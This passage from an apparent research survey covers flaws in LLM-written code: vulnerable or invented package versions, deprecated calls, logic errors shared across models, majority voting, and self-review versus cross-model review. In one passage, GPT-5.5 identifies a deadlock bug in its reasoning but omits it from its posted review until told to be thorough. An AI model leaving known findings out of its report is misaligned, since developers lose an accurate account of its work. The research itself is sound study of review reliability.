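Models also choose versions when they list the packages a program needs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and looked up every version the models chose in a database of known vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability has a CVE number, which, unlike a CWE number, identifies a single flaw in one product.

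When models were prompted to give a version beside each import, 37–56% of their programs, depending on the model, included at least one version with a known vulnerability. Most of the vulnerable versions were rated high or critical severity in vulnerability databases. Depending on the model, 72–91% of the vulnerabilities were public before its training cutoff.

These figures overstate the risk in ordinary code. The study included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, and a program may never use the vulnerable part of a library. When a model gave no version, the study used the latest release as of February 2026 and counted that release's vulnerabilities.

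This substitution probably explains the most common vulnerable version in the results, Django 6.0.1, which the paper lists 400 times across all ten models. That version came out in January 2026, and the paper reports that GPT-5.4 never named a version released after its August 2025 cutoff. The substitution can't explain most of the problem, though. GPT-5.4 stated a version for 95% of its imports, and 46% of its programs still included a vulnerable version.

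The researchers then tried two remedies. The table shows the share of programs with a known vulnerable version.

| Model | Original prompt | Told to avoid known vulnerabilities | Given a recommended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.7% | 54.9% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50.4% | 49.4% | 15.8% |

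A reminder had almost no effect, but supplying a version helped greatly, which suggests that the models lacked the knowledge more than they failed to apply it. A model may have read about a vulnerability without learning exactly which versions contain it. Some risk remained because a few libraries had no version free of known vulnerabilities and models added libraries that were not on the recommended list.

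Upgrading can bring back the problem of outdated calls. For 95% of the vulnerable versions, every release with the same major version number (the 2 in 2.31.0) had known vulnerabilities. Moving to a safe version therefore often requires a major upgrade, and maintainers tend to remove old functions in major releases.

About 11% of the package versions did not match any valid release. Most of these followed the library's usual numbering but had never existed. For example, several models specified version 4.8.0 of the image library `opencv-python`, whose real releases have a fourth number, as in 4.8.0.74.

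Other versions existed but failed to install. Under Python 3.12, installation failed for between 124 (GPT-5.4) and 472 (Qwen3-235B) of 1,000 programs. Sometimes two packages required incompatible versions of a third. In other cases, an old package needed `distutils`, a module that Python 3.12 no longer includes.

On a separate set of tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 chose library versions that suited an older Python. Under Python 3.10, 91% of its programs installed and passed a check of their function calls, but only 34% did under Python 3.12.

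### How far models agree on versions

Across the ten models, 75% of the versions given for `requests`, a library for web requests, were 2.31.0, although the library has more than 50 releases. At least nine of the ten models chose this version, which has known vulnerabilities, so models from different developers and families made the same choice. For NumPy, 43% of the versions given were 1.24.3.

The typical version was also old, with a median release date 9 to 31 months before the cutoff, depending on the model. The 31-month gap, for Qwen3.5-397B, is uncertain because the researchers got its cutoff by asking the model. GPT-5.4's gap was about 16 months.

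Models may do this because they copy the versions that appear most often in public projects. The failure is correlated across models, but as with invented package names, the models have not been compared with programmers, who might copy the same versions from old tutorials.

### What a reviewer can know

If maintainers remove a function after the training cutoffs of both the model that writes the code and the model that reviews it, the function is still current in both models' training data. Using another company's model as the reviewer won't help if its cutoff is similar, but a newer model from the same company might catch the error. A later cutoff only partly solves the problem, because the newest changes have the fewest examples in the training data.

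A model reviewing code might catch a deprecated call that it would have written itself, because seeing the call may be enough to make it recall the deprecation notice. This only helps with changes made before the model's training cutoff, since it has no notice to recall for later ones.

No published study seems to have measured how often reviewers miss deprecated calls. The experiments above tested models writing code, so the claim that models also miss these calls in review is an inference. It is a strong inference for changes made after the training cutoff, if the reviewer can't look anything up, and a weaker one for earlier changes.

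A reviewing model can also reject a valid new function as nonexistent. From memory alone, it can't easily tell a function that maintainers added last month from one that the code's writer invented. Suppose that 20 of a project's library calls name invented functions and 30 name real functions newer than the reviewer's training data. If the reviewer flags every function it doesn't recognise, it catches all 20 invented ones, but 60% of its reports are false alarms. If it accepts unfamiliar names, it misses all 20. As the model ages, the number of calls to real functions it doesn't recognise will grow.

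This error could undo correct work. A writer that has read the latest documentation might use the new function, and a reviewer without that documentation might recommend reverting to the old one.

The closest direct test is *Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026), in which two open models, Qwen2.5 32B and Codestral 22B, each updated 51 pieces of Android code from a deprecated call to its replacement. In one case, the old call set the type of sound with a single number, while the new one needed an object built in several steps. The model built the object with a constant called `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, which doesn't exist.

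GPT-5-mini then reviewed the updates for invented names like this one. It had to give the right explanation as well as the right verdict.

| Code written by | Recall | Precision | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 67% | 67% | 8 |
| Codestral | 56% | 50% | 10 |

So the reviewer approved broken code and rejected valid code, but the knowledge cutoff may not be the reason. The Android class in the example dates from 2014, long before GPT-5-mini's training, and the study doesn't separate new functions from old ones. The test was also small, used one reviewer, and covered invented names, not deprecated calls that the writer had kept.

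### What documentation, warnings and test runs catch

Tileria and colleagues compared the reviewer with a program that looks up every name in Android's official list of classes, functions and constants. The program raised no false alarms, and its recall was 73% on Qwen2.5's code and 90% on Codestral's. It missed some calls that used a real function name with the wrong kinds of input.

Checking API names against a list works only if the list is complete and matches the installed version. Cipollone and colleagues found that `torch.Size`, part of PyTorch since its earliest releases, was absent from the official documentation until July 2024. A checker that relied on that documentation would have rejected a valid name for years.

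Each check catches a different part of the problem:

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for the installed version | Removed or invented functions and parameters | Undocumented changes; wrong order or type of inputs, if it checks only names |
| Compiler or type checker | Missing functions, many wrong inputs, and deprecated calls that maintainers have marked | Changes in behaviour |
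| Installing and running the pinned version | Versions that don't exist or install; removed functions on lines that run | Lines that no test runs; deprecated calls that still work, if nobody reads the warnings |
| Vulnerability database | Versions with known flaws | Flaws that nobody has reported |

In a compiled language such as Java, a call to a missing function normally stops the program from building. In Python, the call usually fails only when the line runs, so an outdated call in a rarely used branch can go unnoticed through many test runs. A type checker, which examines the code without running it, can find such a call earlier.

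Wang, Wu and colleagues measured how well type checking predicts whether a program works. They had GPT-5.4 choose the package versions for 724 tasks with tests. About 77% of its programs installed and passed the type checker, but only around half of those passed the tests. Most of these failures were wrong results, which can come from ordinary logic errors or library changes. More than a third of the programs that failed the installation and type check passed the tests anyway, so a reviewer that treated every such failure as a defect would raise many false alarms.

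Running the program against the pinned version shows whether a call works there, but not whether the project should keep that version. If a project pins PyTorch 1.9, `torch.lstsq` fits a line correctly and passes every test until someone upgrades. Vulnerability checks also go out of date because researchers keep finding flaws in old releases, so a version that passes today may fail next month.

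## Logic errors that look right

A program with a logic error runs and passes simple tests but gives wrong results for some inputs. A reviewer can look up a package in a registry or a function in a library's documentation to check that it exists, but has to work out what a particular program should compute.

### Four kinds of logic error

Suppose a car park charges €2 for every hour or part of an hour, up to €20 a day, and its owner asks a model for a program to calculate the charge. A stay of 2 hours 40 minutes costs €6, and all four of these faulty programs calculate that correctly.

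| Kind of error | What the program does | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong method | Rounds to the nearest hour | 2 hours 10 minutes costs €4, not €6 |
| Missed edge case | Drops the minutes and adds an hour | Exactly 2 hours costs €6, not €4 |
| Omitted behaviour | Has no daily limit | 12 hours costs €24, not €20 |
| Misread specification | Applies one €20 limit to the whole stay | Two full days cost €20, not €40 |

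The boundaries between these kinds of error are loose, but reviewers need different information to find them. Someone who knows that the car park charges for part-hours can find the first two errors by working through a few example stays. The last two programs are internally consistent, so a reviewer can find their errors only by checking them against the request.

*Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) classifies about 21% of the faulty programs from three early models as misreadings of the prompt. Other programs failed because of cruder errors, such as a missing bracket, which a compiler reports.

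Errors that get past tests are still common in later models' code. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) describes solutions that passed all the private tests of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems. On LeetCode, a practice site with its own tests, 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard problems failed.

Models easily omit required behaviour because the normal case works without it. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, asked models for a function that turns `2-5` into the list 2, 3, 4, 5 and a single number into a list of one. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote careful code that strips spaces and rejects a reversed range such as `5-1` with a clear message. But an empty string, `1-2-3` and `-3-5` all crash it with an obscure error about converting text to a number. Every model they tried left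 similar gaps.

Whether these gaps are defects depends on the specification. Claude received only a short request that did not mention malformed input. The rules for handling it were in a longer specification. A reviewer with only the short request would also lack those rules. When Haeri and Ghelichi asked a model to plan tests without the longer specification, its tests caught 2 of 30 bugs.

### The 1986 experiment with coding agents

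The clearest example of a logic error that many models share comes from Ron and colleagues, who repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents instead of students. They gave the original specification and 15 worked examples to Claude Code, Codex, Gemini, Cursor and OpenCode. Each agent ran with several models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each model had to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. This gave 69 combinations of agent, model and language.

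Twelve of the 69 attempts did not produce the required program. Five programs crashed immediately, and four gave a wrong answer in the 200 random acceptance tests. The remaining 48 ran on the same million random inputs. Of these, 27 never failed, 20 failed on fewer than 1,000 inputs each, and one failed on 10,469.

If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but they did so on 429. This comparison understates the problem because the one very unreliable program accounts for most of the expected 115. Among the 17 Rust programs, independent failures would have overlapped about 5 times, but there were 419 shared failures. A recount in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives slightly different totals but the same pattern in all three languages.

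Writing programs in different languages did little to stop them from failing on the same inputs. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the agent had a small effect, with 65% of pairs from the same agent (34 of 52) failing on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different agents (87 of 158).

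### The wrong circle

Two of the specification's 15 conditions caused most of the failures. Both test whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A program should find the smallest circle that contains all three points and compare its radius with the given one. Many of the programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points.

The two circles are the same if the points form a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees. In an obtuse triangle, which has one larger angle, they differ. Take the points (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 1), which form a very flat triangle:

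- The circle through all three points has its centre at (3, −4). Each point is 5 away from that centre, so the radius is 5.
- A circle with its centre at (3, 0) and a radius of 3 passes through the first two points. The third is only 1 away from the centre, so it lies well inside.

If the radius limit is 4, the points fit, because a circle of radius 3 can enclose them. A program that uses the circle through all the points gets a radius of 5 and incorrectly reports that they do not fit.

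In general, if c is the longest side of the triangle and C is the angle opposite it, the circle through the points has radius

R = c / (2 sin C),

while the smallest containing circle of an obtuse triangle has radius c/2. The first is therefore 1/sin C times as large as the second. That is 15% too large at an angle of 120 degrees and twice too large at 150 degrees. A program that makes this mistake gives a wrong answer about three points only when the limit falls between the two radii, which in the example means between 3 and 5.

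Ron and colleagues print part of a faulty Pascal program by Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is a simplified version in Python:

```python
def fits_in_circle(p, q, r, radius):
    a, b, c = sorted([dist(p, q), dist(q, r), dist(r, p)])
    if c > 2 * radius:          # two points are too far apart
        return False
    # missing: if c*c >= a*a + b*b: return True
    return a * b * c / (4 * area(p, q, r)) <= radius
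```

This code wrongly assumes that the circle through the three points is the one the question asks about, but most of it is right. The first check is correct, because no circle can contain two points further apart than its diameter, and it suggests that the writer thought about the problem. The last line is the textbook formula for the circle through three points. A reviewer who checks the formula will find it correct, and one who tries an ordinary triangle will get the right answer.

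Random testing rarely exposes the mistake either. The mistake causes failures on about 419 in a million inputs, so a program that contains it has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. You would need about 7,000 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A single test using a flat triangle and a suitable limit exposes it, but you would have to suspect the mistake to choose that test.

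Ron and colleagues conclude that most of the errors trace back to weaknesses in the specification. That doesn't fit the circle error, since it is clear what it means for three points to fit inside a circle. It better fits a rarer disagreement about angles. Two ways of measuring an angle are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification requires a comparison function that treats nearly equal numbers as equal. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the angle one way and the reference program the other, so they disagreed when the angle was very close to the limit. It is hard to say which method departs from the specification.

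The circle error could come from a shared misconception or just from a hard part of the problem. People's shared mistakes in the 1986 experiment were also mostly in the geometry. But not every model makes the circle error, since all 11 programs from Codex, which ran OpenAI's models, handled the million inputs without a failure.

The study covers one problem, with one program for each combination, so another run could give different counts. The specification has also been public for decades, so models may have learned from the same published solutions. That is a realistic way for models to acquire a shared mistake, but it might make the overlap larger than on a new problem.

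### Twelve models on 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* covers many more problems, though with weaker models. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues took 224 programming-contest problems, leaving out those very easy or very hard for models. Twelve models wrote solutions in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B and several small coding models.

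The researchers first discarded the 41% of solutions that failed any of three basic tests. Another 40% passed every test, and the remaining 19% passed the basic tests but failed others. So about a third of the solutions that looked right at first were wrong.

To measure overlap, the researchers compared the number of tests that two programs both failed, O, with the number expected by chance, E = F₁F₂/T, and divided the difference by its standard deviation:

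Z = (O − E) / √[F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1))].

Suppose two programs each fail 3 of 10 tests. By chance they would share 0.9 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If they fail the same three tests, Z is (3 − 0.9)/0.7 = 3. If they share one failure, Z is about 0.1.

The average was 2.04 on ordinary inputs, and about two-thirds of the pairs overlapped significantly more than would be expected by chance. On edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, the average rose to 3.39. Some of that rise may come from the measure, because two programs with identical failures score √(T − 1) on T tests. That score is 3 for 10 tests but about 4.4 for 20.6, the average number of edge-case tests per problem. The failures probably became more alike on edge cases, but by less than the two averages suggest.

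In this study, the choice of model had the largest effect on which inputs the code got wrong. Failures overlapped more between two programs from the same model than between two from different models, especially on edge cases. Language had a smaller effect, and prompting had almost no effect, even though one of the three prompts asked for unconventional solutions.

Tests that are hard for every model account for part of the overlap in failures, but they can't easily explain why the overlap is greater between programs from the same model than between programs from different models. Some inputs seem to be hard for one model in particular.

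Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 partly correct programs from 15 of the problems to find out why they failed. One problem was to determine whether values on a grid connect, which depends on how they are arranged. Most of its 34 partly correct solutions relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored the layout. The solutions looked quite diverse despite this shared fault, because they had 16 different patterns of failed tests. Half of the 34 came from two small coding models.

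The programs shared a mistaken idea but did not always fail in the same cases, as with the cosine mistake in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Low overlap in failures therefore doesn't show that two writers think differently, and a reviewer with the same idea might approve both programs.

Solutions can also fail together when their method is correct but too slow. In another problem, 254 solutions repeated a step K times instead of calculating the result directly, and ran out of time on large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of these solutions, and the strongest models wrote none.

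### When voting helps

Majority voting, the method behind N-version programming, relies on the assumption, stated in *CoSPlay* (2026), that correct programs give the same outputs while incorrect ones usually go wrong in different ways. The assumption holds often enough to be useful. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026), picking the program whose outputs agreed most with those of the other programs consistently beat the baseline. But *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) points out that voting fails when models make correlated errors, because the most common answer can then be a shared mistake.

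Both effects appear in the experiment by Ron and colleagues. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from their 48 programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs, and no group failed on more than 419 inputs.

Much of that improvement came from outvoting one bad program. Its 10,469 failures account for 218 of the average of 387 failures per program, and the other 47 programs average 173. Voting would have done far better if failures were independent. Chance alone would produce 115 shared failures across the 1,128 pairs of programs, or about 0.1 per pair. A group of three contains three pairs, so it should have failed on about 0.3 inputs per million, not 131.

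The groups also reveal how many programs share the circle error. A group fails when at least two of its members do. If 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, the number of groups with at least two of them is

(153 × 30) + 816 = 5,406,

where 153 is the number of pairs among the 18, 30 is the number of other programs, and 816 is the number of groups made up entirely of the 18. In the experiment, 5,452 groups failed at least once. One more pair of programs with a different shared failure would account for the other 46.

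On those 419 inputs, 30 programs are right and 18 are wrong, so a vote among all 48 would give the correct answer. A random group of three gets it wrong 31% of the time, and a random group of five 27% of the time, so adding programs improves the result only slowly. If more than half of the programs had the error, adding more voters would make the result worse.

Nogueira and colleagues measured how much of the possible benefit voting achieves. They divided the vote's improvement over the average group member by the improvement expected if failures were independent. For example, suppose three programs are each fully correct on 80% of problems, and their vote would reach 90% if their failures were independent. If the vote actually reaches 84%, it achieves 0.4 of the possible gain.

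| Programs in the vote | Groups of three | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Each of the twelve models gained more from voting with other models' programs than with more of its own. The best pair was GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, and groups of three programs from that pair achieved 59% of the possible gain. However, no combination beat the best single model. Votes between GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS were right 97% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-OSS alone.

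Adding a weaker model is less risky in review than in voting, because a reviewer's objection can be checked, whereas a weak program's vote counts as much as a strong one's.

### Do stronger models share more errors or fewer?

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more on wrong answers. Both findings can be true because failing on the same problems is different from giving the same wrong answer.

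Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and asked whether they chose the same wrong answer. Nogueira and colleagues asked whether two programs fail the same tests more often than chance predicts, whatever wrong output they give. Here are two invented pairs of models, each answering 1,000 questions:

| | Strong pair | Weak pair |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by each model | 100 | 500 |
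| Shared errors expected by chance | 10 | 250 |
| Actual shared errors | 10 | 350 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 90% | 50% |

The strong pair is more alike by the measure that Kim and colleagues used, but the weak pair is more alike by the other measure, because the strong models fail together no more often than they would by chance.

The comparisons also pair different models. Most of the twelve models in the contest study were weaker than its best three, so a strong model's average overlap with other models mostly reflects its overlap with weak ones. Weak models make simple mistakes that strong models avoid. When two strong models voted together, they achieved only a moderate share of the possible gain, so their remaining errors were still related. Kim and colleagues found that models agreed most when both were accurate.

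One plausible explanation is that stronger models make fewer simple mistakes, and the subtle ones that remain are more likely to be shared by several models. The circle error fits this pattern. Most of the programs that made it failed on fewer than one input in a thousand, and many failed on exactly the same inputs. But neither study tested this explanation directly, and both used models older than the leading ones of December 2026.

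### Would a reviewer make the same mistake?

These experiments measure the errors models make when writing code. They don't test whether a model that tends to make a certain mistake would also approve another model's program containing it, so that remains a prediction.

A reviewer might or might not catch the circle error. One that solves the problem itself and picks the same formula will take the match with the code as confirmation. Another might notice that the code computes the circle through three points, while the problem is about points that fit inside a circle. One could test for the misconception by asking the model directly whether the smallest circle around three points always passes through all of them. Ron and colleagues did not ask their models this.

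No published study seems to have given these 18 programs to reviewers, along with correct programs to count false alarms. The Codex programs make such a test especially interesting because OpenAI's models avoided the error when writing code and might also be better at spotting it.

Several experiments come close to testing whether models miss the logic errors they share. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* gave five models a requirement and a program that was either correct or had a known bug, and asked whether the program met the requirement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was among the best, accepted only 2–7% of the faulty programs across three benchmarks, but it rejected 26–59% of the correct ones. Across all five models, the most common reason for rejecting correct code was a logic error that wasn't there. People or scripts had deliberately inserted most of the bugs, often by changing an operator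 or a value, so a reviewer had no particular reason to share the mistake. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) has the same limitation, because it used 150 errors planted in documents and code written by a model.

Reviewers may do worse on mistakes that models make naturally. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), the very small model Qwen3-1.7B judged its own solutions to contest problems and accepted about 45% of the wrong ones. That rate isn't comparable with Claude's, because Qwen3-1.7B is far weaker. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) used real failing drafts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but it counted how many drafts a review repaired, not whether the reviewer shared the writer's misconception.

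*Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* contains one clear case of a check repeating the mistake in the program it was checking. A model wrote a program and, separately, a condition that any correct output should satisfy. The condition followed the same flawed steps as the program, so the program passed. Because this is a single example, it doesn't show how often this happens.

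*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that models judging correctness tended to overrate code written by models and underrate code written by people. A shared blind spot would skew ratings in this direction, but so would a general preference for familiar-looking code, and the comparison didn't hold the type of defect constant. When the models wrongly approved a program, it was most often (37% of cases) because they had overlooked wrong behaviour, such as a missing check that the description explicitly asked for.

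Reviewers may tend to miss omitted behaviour, whoever wrote the code. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models search for bugs in 20 real projects as they stood in January 2025. They compared the findings with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months.

| Type of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of models' findings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
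| Unhandled extreme value | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| No branch for a supported kind of input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |

The models therefore concentrated on faults visible in a line of code, and less often reported that something was missing. They also tended to find the same bugs. When all nine runs of GPT-5.6 Luna found one of the maintainers' bugs, another model also found it 87% of the time, compared with only 5% when none of the nine did. Random picks within each type of bug would give 12–17%.

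These failures are correlated, but that doesn't show that the models share a misconception. Some bugs are hard for anyone to find by reading, and maintainers have user reports, which the models lacked. A user who gets an error on a supported format will report it and expose the missing branch, while nobody may ever notice a slightly wrong comparison. The best run found 20.8% of the bugs on the maintainers' list, but other models checked a sample of the unlisted findings and judged 84% of them to be real, so the low overlap doesn't mean that the unlisted findings were false.

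## What happens when a model reviews its own code or another model's

The reviewer can be the model that wrote the code, a different model from the same family, or, least similar, a model from another developer that learned from much of the same public code. Most experiments on code review compare the first and third cases, and few test two different models from one family. None of the experiments discussed here includes a control group of similar defects in people's code, so they can show whether a model does worse on its own code than an outside model does, but not whether all developers' models share a blind spot.

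AI coding products already commonly review their own pull requests. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 248,641 pull requests up to April 2026 that had both an AI author and an AI reviewer. The same product filled both roles in 208,145 of them, and different products did so in 45,269 (a few had both kinds of review). Copilot reviewed 96% of its own pull requests in this group, while other products reviewed almost all of Claude Code's. One product can run several models, so a product reviewing its own pull request may not be using the model that wrote it.

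Three of the four products that both write and review code left, on average, 58–65% more comments on their own pull requests, mainly because of a few very long reviews. Comment counts don't measure accuracy, but they give no sign that these products comment less on their own code.

### Does a model favour its own code?

A model could be more lenient with its own code if it recognised it, but models are bad at recognising their own code. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) showed five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one solution at a time and asked each model whether it had written the solution. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to their own solutions and other models', was 49–58%, and guessing would score 50%.

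When the models were asked to pick their own solution from a pair, most tended to choose the longer one. A model that wrote long solutions therefore seemed to recognise its own work, and one that wrote short solutions scored far below chance. Claude Haiku did prefer its own solutions when it judged quality without knowing which model wrote them. That preference disappeared once the researchers removed comments and type hints and gave the variables neutral names, so Haiku seems to have preferred a style.

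Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models judged their own code less accurately in the conversation where they wrote it than in a new one. They had models write fixes for real software bugs and rate each fix from 0 to 10. In a new conversation, a randomly chosen working fix got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when the model rated the fix in its next turn, and to 89% when it did so in the same response. Most of the change came from higher ratings for fixes that didn't work. Simply telling a model that it had written the code did not have this effect.

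Having a model review its work in a new session is a fairer test of how well it can find its own errors than having it review in the session where it wrote the work, but a new session doesn't always improve the results much. In Song's experiment with planted errors, Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 score of 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the session where it had written the material, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

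Differences in strictness between reviewers can also be larger than any favouritism. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three coding agents scored their own and one another's research papers. Codex gave the lowest scores to every agent's papers and Kimi Code gave the highest, but Kimi Code did not rate its own papers above the others.

### Serious bugs in real pull requests

The largest direct comparison comes from Greptile, a company that sells AI code review. For *Models are worse at reviewing their own code*, Caridad (2026) collected 500 pull requests by Claude Code and 500 by OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each reviewed all 1,000 three times. Another model then checked their comments against a list of known bugs. The table gives the share of serious bugs that each reviewer found.

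| Code by | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Codex | 53.7% | 50.5% |

On each set of code, the outside model did slightly better than the model that wrote it. The post concludes more broadly that both models find more bugs in the other's code than in their own, but this is true only of GPT-5.5. Opus found 60.0% of the bugs in Claude's code and 53.7% of those in Codex's.

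This crossover suggests that each model has some trouble with its own mistakes, since neither a stronger reviewer nor a harder set of bugs would produce it alone. The experiment only approximates a comparison between review by the same model and review by another developer's model. A commit message may name Opus 4.7, but a branch called `codex/` doesn't identify which OpenAI model wrote the code, so some of the "same-model" reviews may be by a different model from the same family.

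The gaps are only 2.0 and 3.2 percentage points, and the post gives no error bars. It mentions about 1,500 known bugs in total but not how many were serious. Suppose that all of them were, that each set had 750, and that the two reviewers disagreed on 30% of them. The standard error of each gap in a single round of reviews would then be

√(0.30 / 750) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

Averaging three rounds would reduce this somewhat, and fewer serious bugs would increase it. On these assumptions, neither gap is clearly different from zero. Their sum is more suggestive, at 5.2 points with a standard error of about 2.8.

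The list of bugs also adds uncertainty, because Caridad built it from review comments and judged which were right from votes, the tone of developers' replies and the later history of the code. It therefore leaves out bugs that nobody had commented on. If AI reviewers wrote many of those comments, it also favours bugs that such models can detect. The post reports no false-alarm rates. Greptile also has a commercial interest in the result, since it now offers a feature that sends each pull request to a different model from the one that wrote it.

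### Do models miss the kinds of bug they write?

Caridad also sorted the bugs into eight categories. The first two columns of figures give each category's share of the bugs in that writer's code, and the last two give each reviewer's recall on serious bugs.

| Category | Claude's bugs | Codex's bugs | Recall, Opus 4.7 | Recall, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing behaviour | 35.1% | 24.2% | 63.3% | 69.0% |
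| Semantic intent | 21.4% | 27.4% | 40.4% | 33.9% |
| Error handling | 18.4% | 22.6% | 59.4% | 55.2% |
| Security | 9.4% | 6.7% | 68.4% | 72.4% |
| Performance | 5.0% | 7.5% | 57.1% | 51.1% |
| Contracts and data formats | 4.7% | 5.2% | 46.6% | 50.2% |
| User interface | 4.3% | 3.6% | 57.9% | 59.3% |
| Build breakage | 1.7% | 2.8% | 58.8% | 82.4% |

In six bug categories, the model with the larger share of the bugs also catches fewer of them in review. The exceptions are contracts and build breakage, where Codex's share is larger but GPT-5.5 is the better reviewer. Caridad suggests that each model has its own mental checklist, and that it both introduces and overlooks the kinds of bugs missing from that list.

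The pattern is weaker than it looks, because a coin toss for each category would produce at least six matches out of eight about 14% of the time. The categories also explain little of the crossover. If we apply each reviewer's recall in each category to the mix of bugs in each model's code, GPT-5.5 should lead by 0.5 points on Claude's code and Opus by 0.6 on Codex's. The actual leads were 2.0 and 3.2, so differences in the mix account for only about a fifth of the effect. This estimate is rough because the categories' shares are based on all bugs and the recall figures only on serious ones. The rest of the effect must come from differences within the categories or from chance. For example, Claude's error-handling bugs might differ in kind from Codex's.

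Both models do worst on semantic intent, where the code apparently does something other than what its author meant. This weakness may be unrelated to who wrote the code. *From Static to Dynamic*, which used pull requests that people had reviewed over several rounds, also found that models were more likely to miss semantically complex defects. A reviewer often has to guess what the author intended, and the code alone may not show it.

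### Bugs that a reviewer finds and does not report

One pull request in Caridad's study contained a function, `batchSet`, that locked items one at a time. If two processes saved overlapping sets of items in different orders, they could deadlock, each waiting forever for a lock the other held. GPT-5.5 listed this in its reasoning as one of two key issues, but its posted review mentioned only the other, a problem with long table names.

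GPT-5.5 did not report this finding, which appeared only in the record of its reasoning. When Caridad added instructions to be thorough, the model posted both issues. Under the built-in instructions for Codex's review command, the model should report only problems that the author would want to fix. In the second attempt, its reasoning shows that it weighed those instructions against Caridad's.

Reporting habits had a large effect on the scores. In early tests, GPT-5.5 posted one or two comments per review, compared with seven or eight from Opus, and its recall was very low until Caridad asked for around seven to ten comments. A lead of two or three points is small compared with that effect. But reporting habits can't easily explain the crossover, as long as each reviewer had the same instructions for both sets of code.

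Opus's reviews, by contrast, included praise for parts of the code, warnings about future risks and problems that would exist only if the code were meant to do something else. These comments can identify a real bug that GPT-5.5 would have left out, but someone has to read all of them.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports that which reviewer looks better depends on the rule for counting findings. Dong took 260 short Python functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Of these, 110 were faulty, having passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and 150 had passed both. The reviewers included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and a stronger Anthropic model, which was used to test review within the same model family. Each reviewer read every function eight times and marked its findings as blocking or advisory.

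| Findings counted | Reviewer | Faulty functions flagged | Correct functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking only | Stronger Claude model | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Blocking only | GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Any | Stronger Claude model | 59.1% | 34.0% |
| Any | GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.5% | 19.3% |

If only blocking findings are counted, the Claude model, which is from the same family as the model that wrote the code, appears to miss almost all the faults. It comes out well ahead when all findings are counted, though with more false alarms. It evidently commented on many faulty functions without marking the problems as blocking. Anyone who measured only blocked changes could have mistaken this for a shared blind spot.

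The two reviewers also ran with different settings. The Claude model ran at a temperature of zero and gave nearly the same verdict each time, so eight readings helped it little. GPT-5.6 Terra's verdicts varied more, and its recall rose from 10.7% with one reading to 30.0% with eight.

### Reviewers that break working code

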